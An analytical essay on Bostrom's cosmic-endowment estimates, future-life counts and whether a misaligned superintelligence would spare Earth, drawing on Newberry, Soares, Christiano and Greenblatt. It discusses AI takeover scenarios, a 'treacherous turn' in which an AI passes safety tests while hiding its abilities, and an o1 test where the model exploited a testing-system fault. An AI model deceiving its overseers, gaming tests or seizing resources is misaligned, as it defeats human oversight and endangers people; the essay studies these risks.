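Bostrom expects the true number to be higher than 10^58, partly because computers could get around Landauer's limit, which applies only to operations that destroy information. A reversible computer keeps all its intermediate results, writes out the answer and then runs the same steps backwards to return to its original state. In principle, it needs energy only to set up the problem and record the answer. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković explain in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* that it still could not run forever on a fixed supply of energy, because it would have to clear memory for new work and correct errors.

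Computing in a colder universe might help too, since Landauer's limit is proportional to temperature. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that the radiation filling space will cool for about another 1.4 trillion years, to a minimum of roughly 2.7 × 10^−30 degrees above absolute zero. A joule could then power about 10^30 times as many operations as it can now. They conclude that the mass of the Earth alone, turned into energy then, could power more computing than the whole observable universe could today. If a civilisation could save all its energy until then, Bostrom's 10^58 would become 10^88.

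This gain depends on the computer having to release its waste heat into the radiation around it. Sandberg and colleagues point out that, instead of using energy, a computer could erase bits by using up an ordered resource, such as particles whose spins all point the same way. If the universe has large supplies of such resources, a civilisation could use them now and would have much less to gain by waiting.

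Starlight is also only a small part of the energy in matter. Newberry, citing the philosopher Toby Ord, notes that stars will radiate less than 0.1 per cent of their mass as light. Stars make up less than 10 per cent of ordinary matter, according to Olson, and most of the rest is thin gas in and between galaxies. Converting all ordinary matter into usable energy would multiply Bostrom's total by more than 10,000. *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, another supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes one possible step in this direction, star lifting. An advanced civilisation or an AI would draw hydrogen out of a star and fuse it in a reactor, where it could capture almost all the fusion energy. Olson suggests feeding matter into microscopic black holes and using the radiation they give off. He calls his numbers for how much matter could be converted,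 and how fast, "effectively pure guesses".

The physicists Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman calculated that the accelerating expansion of the universe limits any civilisation to about 1.35 × 10^120 operations, a limit far above Bostrom's 10^85.

### One quantity with two uses

The reachable stars could power 10^85 operations, whoever owned them. In the box, Bostrom first compares this figure with the 10^31 to 10^44 operations it might take to simulate all nerve cell activity in the history of life on Earth.

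Sandberg and colleagues use computing as a rough measure of how much a civilisation could achieve, whatever its goal. It could run happy minds if it wanted happiness, or run calculations and store the results if it wanted knowledge. Similarly, Olson's equations for expansion don't depend on the motive. A civilisation might spread across the universe to build an enormous brain, or the same expansion could start by accident if somebody switched on a self-improving AI with a crude goal and too few safeguards.

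Bostrom's discussion is just as general. He leads up to the box by asking how much ability a patient, undivided agent that was careful about risks and had no rivals would need to take over much of the accessible universe. The threshold seems low to him, and according to the summary in *Superintelligence 8*, human intelligence would be enough. An AI could meet the same conditions.

Bostrom converts operations into lives by dividing the total by the number of operations needed for one life, but he could have divided by the number needed for something else. If the paperclip factory's AI needed 10^27 operations to check one paperclip thoroughly, the same stars could power 10^58 checks, and nobody would think it a tragedy if those checks never took place.

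To treat the result of this division as a measure of loss, Bostrom also needs three moral judgements: that an emulated life can be good, that it is a loss if such a life never begins, and that these losses add up, so that losing 10^58 lives is vastly worse than losing one. *Superintelligence 8* calls the 10^85 operations "equivalent" to 10^58 emulated lives, but this means only that the operations would be enough to run that many lives. The three judgements are not questions of physics, and neither is whether an AI's own use of the computing might have some value.

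### Is a human life the right unit?

Nobody knows how much computing a human mind requires. Arbital's entry *Cosmic endowment* assumes 100 billion neurons with 1,000 synapses each and 100 operations per synapse per second, which gives 10^16 operations per second, a hundredth of Bostrom's figure. Arbital calls this estimate "handwavy" and doubts that 100 operations a second could faithfully simulate a synapse. It also doubts that human brains use their computing power efficiently. If they don't, an equally rich mind might need less.

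A larger problem is that there may be no reason to run minds like ours. Elsewhere in the book, Bostrom describes an AI whose final goal is pleasure. To get as much pleasure as possible from its resources, it might simulate only the brain's reward circuits and leave out memory, perception and language. Many of its minds might share most of their machinery. We could not divide such a system's operations by 10^27 to work out how many human lives it was worth, and it might not contain separate individuals to count.

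Even minds like ours would be hard to count. In later work with Carl Shulman, Bostrom considered digital minds that were practically immortal, could be copied at will and might feel far more intense pleasure than people do. If one of them lived for a billion years, Bostrom's method would count it as ten million lives of a century each. It is unclear whether running a thousand exact copies of the same happy day on a computer would be a thousand times as good as running it once. Some advanced societies might be more like swarms, in which the individual matters less than the whole.

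Researchers who use these figures usually set the problem aside. Newberry assumes that "human-life-equivalents" will still be a meaningful moral unit after billions of years. Pablo and Leo wrote in one version of their entry that they counted humans only for convenience and were not trying to settle which beings matter morally. These doubts make the exponent much less informative than it looks, but they don't show that the future would be worth less. A swarm or a very long-lived mind could be worth more than the human lives the same resources would support.

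### Newberry's estimate of future lives

Bostrom estimated how many lives there is room for. Newberry wanted to know how many we should expect, allowing for the chance that humanity dies out early or never leaves the Earth. He found no serious earlier attempt to calculate this.

He first assumes that people never leave Earth. He thinks, based on the fossil record and the rate of natural disasters, that a species like ours might last a million years, or 10,000 centuries. At 11 billion lives per century, that makes about 10^14 lives. The Sun gives off roughly two billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so if people settled the Solar System, it could support about 2 × 10^19 people at a time. Over 2.5 billion years, this would round to 10^27 lives. For digital minds spread over the reachable universe, he estimates 10^54 lives.

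His largest scenario can be compared with the estimates by Bostrom and Arbital:

| | Stars | Minds per star at one time | Duration in years | Lives of 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | 2 × 10^20 | 10^29 | 3 × 10^10 | 6 × 10^57 |
| Arbital | 4 × 10^20 | 10^25 | 10^9 | 4 × 10^52 |
| Newberry | about 10^21 | 10^23 | 10^12 | 10^54 |

Arbital's total is at least 10^54 years of life. Its inputs would allow 10^26 minds per star, ten times as many as it states. Newberry's number of minds per star is a million times smaller than Bostrom's because he gives each mind 20 watts instead of a thousandth of a watt and reserves only 1 per cent of the starlight for them. He also assumes that the minds run for longer, which makes up part of the difference. The three estimates agree fairly well about the stars and differ mostly in how many minds a star could support.

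Allowing for the chance that none of this happens, Newberry puts the expected number of future lives at about 10^30. This is hard to reconcile with his largest scenario, because even a one-in-a-million chance of 10^54 lives would add 10^48 to the expected number. The 10^30 figure matches his estimate for digital minds that never leave the Solar System.

Newberry describes the report as a working draft that probably contains errors, and his example of a very sceptical reader seems to contain one. This reader gives humanity a 1 in 10,000 chance of settling the Solar System and no chance of going further, and expects a trillionth of humanity's resources to go to digital minds. Newberry says the reader should still expect 10^28 future lives. But a 1 in 10,000 chance of 10^27 lives gives an expected total of only 10^23 lives, and the digital minds add about a thousandth to that. The corrected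 figure is still a trillion times the roughly 100 billion people Newberry estimates have ever lived.

The doomsday argument, proposed by the physicist Brandon Carter, gives a different reason for doubt. If everyone who will ever live stood in a line in order of birth, you would be very unlikely to be among the very first. But if 10^58 people are going to exist, everyone born so far is in the first 10^−47 of the line. The argument's supporters conclude that the total is probably much smaller.

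Newberry answers that many philosophers reject this reasoning. Some hold that you should also expect to find yourself in a world with many people, because more people means more chances for you to be one of them. This expectation exactly cancels the effect of your place in the line. He adds that the doomsday argument provides at most a starting estimate, which we should then revise using other evidence about the future.

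His remaining reply is that the doomsday argument, taken literally, implies an infinite expected population. It gives a one in N chance that the total will exceed N times the number born so far, so the probabilities shrink only as fast as the totals grow, and the average is infinite. But this reply works only if the population could be infinite. If physics caps it at 10^58, the same probabilities give an average of about 10^13, roughly a hundred times the number of people born so far. Anyone who accepts the doomsday argument could therefore agree with Bostrom that the universe has room for 10^58 lives and still expect almost all of that room to stay empty.

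## Whether the argument for catastrophe uses the value of the cosmos

Nobody needs an opinion about those 10^58 lives to follow Bostrom's argument that a superintelligence might destroy humanity. He didn't set the argument out formally, but John Danaher, the philosopher who commented on infrastructure profusion, reconstructed it from chapter 8 in six steps:

1. The first superintelligence could gain a decisive strategic advantage, and so be in a position to shape the future of all intelligent life from Earth.
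2. Almost any level of intelligence can go together with almost any final goal, so a superintelligence need not have humane goals.
3. A superintelligence is likely to want certain things as means to its goal, including resources without limit.
4. So the first superintelligence could have the power to shape the future, a goal that no human shares, and a reason to keep gathering resources.
5. Human bodies contain useful materials, and people need many other resources close at hand to survive.
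6. So the first superintelligence could have both the power and a reason to do things that lead to human extinction.

Steps 4 and 6 are conclusions, and the rest are premises. None of the premises is about what the universe is worth.

Step 1 comes closest to using the value of the cosmos, because it mentions the future of life from Earth, but the argument requires much less than that. An AI that controlled the Earth for a single year, and had no influence afterwards, would have time to kill everybody. Step 3 could also be weaker, because the AI only has to want more resources than people can spare, not unlimited resources. The conclusion about extinction still follows if we weaken both steps.

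In the Karlsruhe argument map, *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, the argument for extinction has three premises: that a superintelligence could control any resources on Earth, that intelligence doesn't determine goals, and that all superintelligent systems are likely to want as many physical resources as possible. This argument doesn't use cosmic value either. The map makes a stronger claim than Danaher does, though. Its premise about resources applies to superintelligent systems "no matter what their final goals", while Bostrom claims only that resources help with a wide range of goals. Gallow's AI whose goal is to fetch a quart of milk as fast as possible is a plausible exception to the map's premise. The map also concludes that extinction is likely, while Danaher concludes only that it could happen. The map's take-over argument ends with the extinction of human civilisation "as we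 know it", which could in principle happen while many people were still alive.

The argument for catastrophe can treat the stars as raw material without relying on their value. According to AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, an agent that wants things to go a certain way has a reason to control anything that gives it leverage, which could mean every resource in the universe. Suppose one person wants everything to be red and another wants everything to be a cube. They could agree on red cubes, but if either project might fail for lack of energy, they are probably at odds. They would compete for the stars' energy, and neither would have to care how many people it could support.

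The value of future lives might help to cause the deaths if an AI's makers made creating those lives its goal. An AI told to fill the universe with happy minds might take the Earth apart to build its first probes. The happy minds would play the same part in the argument as paperclips, that of the AI's final goal, and people would die whether or not the makers were right to want those minds.

### How likely and how bad

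We can write the chance of ruin as a product. Let a be the chance that the first superintelligence gains a decisive strategic advantage, b the chance that such an AI has a goal that conflicts with ours, c the chance that this goal gives it a reason to take what people need, and d the chance that it then does so and nobody survives. Each chance assumes that the earlier conditions hold. Then

P = a · b · c · d

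If each of the four were one half, P would be 1/16, or about 6 per cent. These numbers are only an illustration. The number of lives at stake, L, comes in afterwards, when we ask how bad the risk is:

expected loss = P · L

L, the number of lives at stake, is about eight billion if we count only people now alive and 10^58 if we count everyone the stars could support. Using the larger number makes the risk vastly more important without changing the probability of catastrophe.

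Danaher's six steps barely constrain P, because they establish only what could happen. Bostrom needs more to call ruin a plausible default. Agar (2016), in *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, accuses him of confusing two claims. The first is that progress in AI will probably produce a superintelligence that forms the goal of making humanity extinct. The second is that if a superintelligence formed that goal, we could do little to stop it. Agar thinks Bostrom's thought experiments support only the second, and that it gives us no reason to delay research.

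Agar expects engineers to solve the problem of controlling AI as they go along. He points out that in 2015 the best electric car could travel only 435 kilometres on a single charge, but everyone could see roughly how engineers would build a better battery, whereas nobody could see how to travel back in time to catch a live Tyrannosaurus. He thinks control is like the battery problem because machines gain the ability to make plans and act on them only gradually. IBM's Watson, for example, beat the best human players at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011 and could name Christchurch as New Zealand's second-largest city, but it couldn't plan a trip there. Agar thinks this slow progress gives people ample protection.

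The comparison with batteries is imperfect because, unlike a battery, a misaligned AI might have a reason to seem better than it is, if it depended on people who would otherwise switch it off. Agar's first claim is also stronger than Bostrom needs, because the AI in Bostrom's argument doesn't have to form the goal of killing everyone. People could die as a side effect of some other project. And machines have become much better at planning since Watson, so Watson's clumsiness is no longer much reason for reassurance. All of this is a disagreement about P, and it doesn't depend on the value of the cosmos.

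Danaher is uneasy about Bostrom's warning of a "treacherous turn", in which a misaligned AI passes every safety test and later turns on people. He accepts that this is conceivable but thinks believing it has troubling implications. If we accept it, no amount of good behaviour can rule out a later betrayal, and a dangerous AI might already exist and be hiding its abilities. He expects someone who reasons about probabilities as Bostrom does to worry less as reassuring evidence accumulates, but he doesn't find this qualification in the chapter.

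How much reassurance people need does depend on L. Suppose that years of successful tests reduced P to one in a trillion. The expected number of deaths among people now alive would be 0.008, so it would be reasonable to stop worrying if only they counted. But the expected loss of future lives would still be 10^46. Agar advises us not to let fear of very improbable disasters delay the benefits of AI, which is very hard to accept if the 10^58 future lives count as well.

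The Karlsruhe map likewise ends by moving from the risk to what governments and researchers should do about it. One argument there supports starting a large research effort soon, because people will prepare seriously for superintelligence only after such an effort is under way. An early effort would also take longer to succeed, because it would build on less advanced technology, so people would have more time to prepare. The argument assumes that more time is better, which depends on what people lose while they wait, and therefore on which people we count.

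### A version with the stars among its premises

One critic, who wrote a five-part response to *Superintelligence*, reconstructs Bostrom's argument differently. The critic's third premise is that a superintelligence with a decisive advantage would probably capture most of the cosmic endowment. The fourth is that, without great care or luck, its goals by then would not match ours. Together they imply that most of the reachable universe would go to purposes that people don't share. Unlike Danaher's, this conclusion includes no claim that anyone dies.

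The critic considers the capture of the endowment essential to Bostrom's case and thinks it is why Bostrom calculates how many lives the stars could hold. In this version of the argument, the premise establishes the size of the loss.

The critic's first objection is that a superintelligence could have goals that don't fit with expansion, such as preserving untouched nature, keeping its activities inside the Solar System or using resources sparingly, and that its developers might well choose such goals. The second is that other civilisations might be in the way. The critic thinks the universe is so old and large that our AI would almost certainly not be the first to spread through it. A commenter answered with a link to a paper that makes other civilisations seem less likely. The critic replied that the objection was only that Bostrom's argument depends on a particular explanation of why we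 see no aliens.

Both objections could succeed without reducing the risk to people on Earth. The critic accepts that an AI out of control could still do great harm on Earth and even spread to nearby stars, and claims only that Bostrom's huge numbers lose much of their force. That is fair, but it means that capturing the endowment is essential only to the conclusion about the endowment, and the argument that people on Earth are at risk doesn't need it. Some of the modest goals the critic suggests might not protect people either. An AI that valued untouched nature above everything else could easily decide that people were the main threat to nature.

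### Extinction and lost potential

Under Bostrom's definition, an event is an existential catastrophe if it wipes out all "Earth-originating intelligent life", or if it drastically and permanently destroys the potential such life has to develop in desirable ways. Whether a species has died out is a question of fact, but to decide whether an event has destroyed a potential for desirable development, we also have to know which developments are desirable and how much of that potential must be lost for the destruction to count as drastic.

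The extinction limb may not cover an AI that killed every human being and carried on. A superintelligence built on Earth would be intelligent and would have originated on Earth, so if it also counts as life, Earth-originating intelligent life would not be extinct. To call this an existential catastrophe, Bostrom would have to rely on the potential limb and judge that whatever the AI went on to do was worth much less than what people could have done. The deaths of all human beings would be enough under the wording in the abstract of his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, which describes threats that could cause "our extinction" or destroy the potential of intelligent life from Earth.

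Many readers take the older meaning for granted. Agar quotes Bostrom's phrase "existential catastrophe" and tells his readers to read it as "human extinction". But *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an essay about whether reducing such risks should be the top moral priority, treats extinction as neither necessary nor sufficient for existential catastrophe. Extinction would not be catastrophic in this sense if, for example, humanity had slowly given way to successors who lived at least as well as we do. The essay also describes three catastrophes without extinction: a stable global dictatorship that nobody ever escapes, an evolutionary process that wears away everything of value, and a misaligned AI that takes control and creates a nearly worthless future but keeps some humans alive, much as we keep giant pandas.

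The dictatorship would be a catastrophe even if people could never have left the Earth, because it would ruin the lives of everyone born under it. So the potential limb always requires a view about what a good future would be, but it requires the loss claim only when the harm consists of losing the stars.

### The value clause in infrastructure profusion

Bostrom defines infrastructure profusion as turning large parts of the reachable universe into equipment, with the harmful side effect that humanity never realises its "axiological potential" (axiology is the study of value). Bostrom himself therefore refers to unrealised value.

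The EA Forum's entry on infrastructure profusion refers instead to "long-term" potential, and describes the goal as what impedes it. Bostrom attributed the harm to building the infrastructure, which makes more sense, because turning the Solar System into computers would impede that potential and merely wanting to evaluate the Riemann hypothesis would not.

Taken literally, the definition doesn't fit that example well. An AI that stopped at the edge of the Solar System would have used one star out of 2 × 10^20, which is not a large part of the reachable universe. Everyone would be dead, but deaths aren't part of the definition. The definition fits much better a case where the AI covers every star except the Sun with machinery and leaves the Earth alone.

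Bostrom needs the clause about value, or something in its place, to distinguish the failure from a case where an AI spreads to other stars at people's request and for their benefit, which would also turn large parts of the universe into infrastructure. Katja Grace's summary in *Superintelligence 12* suggests a simpler way to do this. She writes that the AI redirects most resources to infrastructure "at our expense". If solar collectors cover all the farmland, that is at people's expense whatever the stars are worth. Infrastructure profusion could therefore be defined, without referring to the value of the cosmos, as any construction by an AI that kills people or takes away what they need to live. This definition would include the Riemann example and exclude an AI that left the Earth alone.

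### Malignant failures in which nobody dies

Infrastructure profusion is one of what Bostrom calls three malignant failure modes, along with perverse instantiation and mind crime. A project to build superintelligence can also fail harmlessly, for instance by running out of money. According to Grace's summary, a malignant failure allows no second try, and it requires a great deal of prior success because only an extremely capable machine could do so much damage.

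Grace defines a malignant failure as one that involves human extinction, and contrasts it with the many failures in which the AI doesn't do much. EA Forum's *Malignant AI failure mode* defines it as one that results in an existential catastrophe, which is also how Bostrom uses the term. Some of Bostrom's examples are malignant by the second definition but not by Grace's. In one, an AI told to make people happy implants electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains, which could happen without anyone dying. If the AI did this to all of humanity, the failure wouldn't fit Grace's contrasting group either, because the AI would have done a great deal.

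It is malignant on the other definition if constant pleasure with nothing else in life counts as a drastic loss of potential. Most people would say that it does, but a strict hedonist, who thinks pleasure is the only thing worth having, might call the project a success. This disagreement is about what makes a life good, and it could arise over a single patient.

Mind crime, in which an AI mistreats morally significant processes inside its own computers, is harder to classify. For example, an AI that wanted to understand human psychology might simulate people in enough detail for them to have experiences, then delete them when it had learned what it needed. Grace mentions that an AI might also simulate people to blackmail somebody, or to make people outside the simulation unsure whether they were simulated themselves.

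A member of the reading group doubted that mind crime was malignant in Bostrom's sense, because it doesn't stop actual human beings from going about their lives and could easily happen twice, so people might well get a second try. This seems right by that definition. But if simulated people matter as much as we do, an AI that created and deleted a trillion of them would have killed more than a hundred times as many people as are now alive. Neither of the claims about the universe covers this harm, because the AI hasn't taken anything that human beings need, and its victims were alive, unlike people who never began to live. Bostrom introduces mind crime as a failure especially for projects that have moral aims, which may best explain why it is on his list.

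The loss claim can even make mind crime look tolerable. Another member of the group discussed an AI that mistreats simulated people only until it is mature enough to recognise that its own values forbid this. He was inclined to call this a qualified success because the good done later would exceed the harm, though large, by many orders of magnitude. Fixing the fault might therefore be a mistake if it even slightly raised the chance of an unfriendly AI arriving first. He added that if the AI's values were at fault and the mistreatment never stopped, the harm might outweigh any good the AI ever did.

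That reasoning depends on a vast and happy future that makes up for almost anything done on the way to it. Without that future, nothing offsets the harm to the simulated victims. Someone else in the discussion gave a reason not to dismiss these victims too quickly. If there were 63 billion simulated human beings and seven billion who appeared to be real, each of us would have a 90 per cent chance of being simulated. Anyone who thought simulated people didn't matter would then probably be simulated himself, and wrong about whether he mattered. There is no evidence that so many simulations exist, but the argument is a fair reason not to assume that the victims must be other people.

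### Four cases

Four imaginary cases help show when each claim matters. In the table, the extinction limb means human extinction, because under the literal wording some answers would depend on whether an AI is alive.

| Case | Mechanism claim | Extinction limb | Loss claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI kills everyone and then stops | Not an example, because unlimited resource acquisition isn't what kills people | Catastrophe | Up to 10^58 lives lost |
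| An AI kills everyone in a universe where nothing beyond the Solar System is within reach | An example, because the AI takes all it can and people die as a result | Catastrophe | Perhaps 10^27 to 10^30 lives lost |
| An AI takes every other star but leaves people the Earth for good | Right about the resources, wrong about the deaths | No catastrophe | All but about 10^17 of 10^58 lives lost |
| A well-aligned AI expands with human consent | Doesn't apply, because the AI isn't misaligned | No catastrophe | No loss, if good lives fill the stars |

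An AI asked to prevent all future wars might kill everyone with a virus, check that nobody had survived and switch itself off. The mechanism claim would not explain these deaths, since the AI would need little more than a laboratory. So resource acquisition is only one route to extinction, and an AI with no use for cosmic resources could still be dangerous. The loss might be smaller than it appears, because another intelligent species could later evolve on Earth and use the endowment, but eight billion people would still be dead.

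The closed Solar System is a stricter test than removing premises, because it puts the distant stars out of reach as well as leaving them out of the calculation. The AI still has as much reason to take farmland and sunlight, and perhaps more, since it cannot go elsewhere. The same number of people die in the same way, but fewer lives could have followed. Newberry estimated 10^27 human lives for a settled Solar System and about 10^30 lives for digital minds. On the loss claim, this disaster is at most 10^−28 times as bad as the same disaster in our universe.

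When a well-aligned AI expands with human consent, it may use the same probes and solar collectors as a paperclip maximiser and take just as many stars, yet nobody dies or loses anything they wanted to keep. But the loss claim can apply even when everyone consents. *Beyond Existential Risk* considers rich future people who spend their resources on endless temples to their favourite god. If everyone alive agreed to use the stars this way and an obedient AI carried out the plan, this would still be an enormous loss under the loss claim, because 10^58 people would never exist.

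An AI that leaves people the Earth must also leave them the Sun, since a Dyson sphere around it would cut off their light. Earth would still have room for nearly 10^17 more human lives over the next billion years. Humanity would die out eventually, but no sooner than if it had never settled space. The AI would have gathered resources on the scale Bostrom predicts without causing the deaths he expects to follow.

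If the loss claim is right, this is practically as bad as killing everyone, because people would keep only about one part in 10^41 of what they might have had. Someone who counted only lives would see little difference between eight billion people living out their lives, with children and grandchildren, and all of them being murdered. Without the loss claim, it is hard to name a serious harm, at least if people on Earth remain free to run their own affairs. The panda case in *Beyond Existential Risk* is not quite the same, because the AI there takes the rest of the universe and also disempowers people, which many of us would object to even if only Earth were at stake.

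Counting future lives may not be enough to make the loss of the stars a catastrophe. It also matters how their value adds up. Bostrom's comparison treats twice as many equally good lives as twice as good. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a different view, on which value has a ceiling. If v_i is the well-being of person i, the value of a whole future is

V = f(Σ v_i)

where f always rises as total well-being rises but never goes above some maximum. If the maximum is low enough, a very good future on Earth could come close to it, and 10^58 further lives would add little. The AI would have taken nearly all the matter and energy in reach, but only a small part of the value.

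To make this view plausible, the essay imagines a hundred billion people living at any one time, all wonderfully happy and free, without war or needless suffering. By common-sense standards, this is close to the best possible future. The essay notes that, on the same standards, a guarantee of this future is preferable to a 0.1 per cent chance of something even better and a 99.9 per cent chance of painless extinction. Adding up the lives gives the opposite answer. A hundred billion people at a time for a billion years makes 10^18 lives of a century each, while a 0.1 per cent chance of 10^58 lives is worth 10^55 lives in expectation. The essay accepts that a ceiling on value is intuitive, but concludes that it doesn't succeed as a defence of Bostrom's priorities. The people in its example may also live beyond the Earth if they choose, which the AI in our case would not allow.

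Whether we call the loss of the stars an existential catastrophe can affect what people do about it. Bostrom's rule of thumb, Maxipok, is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. Suppose a future in which humanity shares the stars is worth 100, one in which people keep only the Earth is worth 10, and extinction is worth 0, and that their chances are 50, 20 and 30 per cent respectively. A research project that halved the chance of people keeping only the Earth could change these to 60, 10 and 30 per cent. The expected value of the future would then rise from 52 to 61.

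If keeping only the Earth counts as an existential catastrophe, the project raises the chance of an OK outcome from 50 to 60 per cent, and Maxipok recommends it. If it doesn't count, the chance is 70 per cent with or without the project, and Maxipok gives no reason to fund it. *Beyond Existential Risk* has a formula that keeps track of both kinds of benefit. Let P be the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the average value of the future if we do avoid it, with b for doing nothing and x for carrying out the project. The gain is

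(P_x − P_b) · K_b + P_x · (K_x − K_b)

The first term is the benefit of making catastrophe less likely, and the second is the benefit of making the future better if there is no catastrophe. If keeping only the Earth doesn't count as a catastrophe, P stays at 0.7 while K rises from about 74.3 to 87.1, so the whole gain of 9 is in the second term. If it does count as one, K stays at 100 and the whole gain of 10 is in the first term. The gain is one point higher in this case because the formula values every catastrophe at zero, even one in which people live well on Earth for a billion years.

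## Whether an AI with a universe to use would spare the Earth

An AI that left people the Earth and the Sun would give up only one star in 2 × 10^20. It could still have a reason not to spare them, because the expansion of space keeps carrying galaxies out of range and the material it can use soonest is on the Earth. An AI that wants as many stars as possible loses some of them whenever it waits, and it loses more in a universe with so many stars to reach.

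### The price of a star and the price of a month

*The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (Yudkowsky, 2024) puts the Earth's share of the Sun's light at 4.5 × 10^−10, or about one part in two billion. An AI with a Dyson sphere could leave a gap that lets this light through to the Earth and keep the rest.

Waiting would lose far more resources. In the journal *Utilitas*, Bostrom (2003) estimated that cutting the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth delaying the settlement of space by over ten million years. This implies that a year's delay loses less than a billionth of what a civilisation could ever have, though even a billionth is a great many stars.

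| What the AI gives up | Number of stars | Share of all reachable stars |
|---|---|---|
| The sunlight that falls on the Earth | 4.5 × 10^−10 | 2 × 10^−30 |
| The Sun | 1 | 5 × 10^−21 |
| One month | up to 2 × 10^10 | up to 8 × 10^−11 |
| The Milky Way | about 10^11 | 5 × 10^−10 |
| One year | up to 2 × 10^11 | up to 10^−9 |

At the highest rate in the table, an AI would lose more by waiting 0.2 milliseconds than by giving up the Sun forever. The most important factor is therefore how long people would delay the AI.

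Sparing the Earth would delay an AI because its expansion would have to start here. *On eating the Sun*, a post from January 2025, points out that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years, so it is the obvious source of material. But an AI would need machines to take the Sun apart, and the mines, factories and power stations that could build the first ones are on the Earth. Running them at full capacity could ruin the climate long before any Dyson sphere blocked the sunlight.

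In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt estimates that keeping people alive would probably slow an AI's expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. In the online discussion of the notes, a commenter asked whether the AI could avoid using the Earth for raw material, since starting from the Moon and then Mercury would be slower. Greenblatt answered that it could expand at full speed until it was able to build shelters, then pause while it moved people into them. Leaving the Earth itself intact would cause a longer delay, though probably still under a year and at most three. The least demanding way he gives of keeping people physically alive would therefore leave them in shelters on a planet whose oceans may have boiled. Keeping them only as brain emulations might take far less, perhaps a trillionth of the AI's resources.

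### An AI that doesn't care at all

Soares, in *But why would the AI kill us?*, considers an AI that is completely indifferent to people and can achieve more of what it wants with more resources. It could burn plants and animals for energy. The Sun has vastly more, but the AI can take both, as long as it gets more energy from the biosphere than it spends collecting it. If it encloses the Sun, the Earth freezes, and people die even if the AI never touches them. Soares also thinks killing people looks easier than guarding against them building a rival superintelligence.

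The energy in the biosphere gives an AI only a weak motive to destroy it. Soares recalls, without having checked, that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area. A finished Dyson sphere would collect as much energy in less than a thousandth of a second as burning the whole biosphere would yield. The biosphere's energy could matter only at the start, while the AI was short of power. Carl Shulman, replying to Soares, also doubted that guarding people would take many resources. Several superintelligent guards for each person would not need much more than it takes to feed that person, and feeding everyone would take a minute part of the AI's resources.

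The risk that an AI would enclose the Sun is harder to dismiss, and Yudkowsky builds his essay on it. He is arguing against the "e/accs", or effective accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible. He says they claim that superintelligences will leave the Earth alone because the Solar System is so large. Yudkowsky compares the Earth's share of sunlight to $77 out of the $170 billion owned by the businessman Bernard Arnault. Arnault could easily afford to give you $77, but that is no reason to expect that he will. Even if he spent his fortune on random things at $77 each, he could buy only about two billion of them, and probably none would be the one you had in mind.

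To pay for their sunlight, people would have to use it to make something the AI valued more than whatever it could make with the same light. Economists have known since David Ricardo that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, the more productive country specialises in buns and trades for hot dogs, which cuts its work from 26 hours to 25 and its neighbour's from 50 to 45. But the calculation assumes that both countries continue to exist, so it doesn't show that trading with a neighbour is more profitable than taking its land. Horses were still sent to the glue factory once people had cars.

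The argument requires at least one AI that wants all the sunlight. Yudkowsky thinks companies will build one because they want AIs that persist with hard problems. He cites a test in which OpenAI's o1 was supposed to break into a piece of software, but the software had failed to start. o1 found another fault in the testing system, used it to start the software, and had the software print the answer. This is good evidence of persistence at an assigned task, but weaker evidence that an AI would want anything outside its task.

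Yudkowsky also argues that an AI with many modest goals would still enclose the Sun if just one of its desires, out of a hundred, could always be satisfied a little better with more energy. Even a lazy AI might build an ambitious one to save itself work.

Yudkowsky doesn't think the size of the Solar System matters much either way. If an AI wanted people to live, it could keep them alive in a much smaller one. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, about five millionths of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, not counting the energy lost in growing food. If the AI doesn't want people to live, he expects it to take their sunlight however little it gains.

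### Caring a very small amount

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thinks this leaves out the most likely case, an AI that cares about people very slightly. In a reply to Soares, he guessed that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by between a billionth and a trillionth. With so little to gain, an AI with even a tiny preference for leaving people alive would spare them. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting nature, on treating fictional characters well and on respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. Christiano expects an AI's preferences to be messy too, and sees many ways it might come to care a little about the civilisation that made it.

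Soares replied that his essay was only about an AI with no concern for people. He does not expect slight concern to appear by itself. He thinks that making an AI care even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it becomes vastly more capable and reflects on its goals, is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. He also doubts that an AI with some liking for humans would keep the ones that already exist. People who decided to preserve nature might redesign it so that wild animals no longer suffered, and an AI might likewise replace us with something it liked better, which Soares counts as killing us.

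A commenter on Greenblatt's notes extended this worry. If very weak preferences can decide what happens to the Earth, a weak preference for leaving people alone has to compete with weak preferences for making the planet beautiful, restoring its ecosystems or ridding it of cancer, and an AI could satisfy any of those by removing the people. Greenblatt replied that keeping people alive takes so few resources that an AI could do it and still do something else to the planet. That works if the AI wants a beautiful Earth and is happy to house people elsewhere, but not if it wants an altered version of the people.

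### A share of the universe or a number of stars

Christiano and Greenblatt both describe the resources needed to spare people as a fraction of the total. Critics of the notes objected to this because a billionth of the reachable universe is a galaxy or more. One commenter compared the AI to a shopper who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents. Unless he gets tired of peaches, the shopper spends his whole budget on them rather than setting aside 1 per cent for apples.

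We can put the disagreement in symbols. Let N be the number of stars the AI could reach, and suppose that sparing people costs it one star, the Sun, plus a delay of t years, with each year losing a billionth of the total. The cost in stars is

C = 1 + 10^−9 · t · N

For a delay of one month, this is about 80,000 stars if N is 10^15, and about 17 billion if N is 2 × 10^20. Suppose the AI values people's survival as much as a million stars. It spares them in the smaller universe and kills them in the larger one. Now suppose it is willing to spend a billionth of whatever it has. The cost as a share of the total is

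C / N = 1/N + 10^−9 · t

which is about 8 × 10^−11 in both universes, so it spares people in both. A larger universe is more dangerous for us if the AI's concern is worth a fixed number of stars, and no more dangerous if its concern is worth a fixed share.

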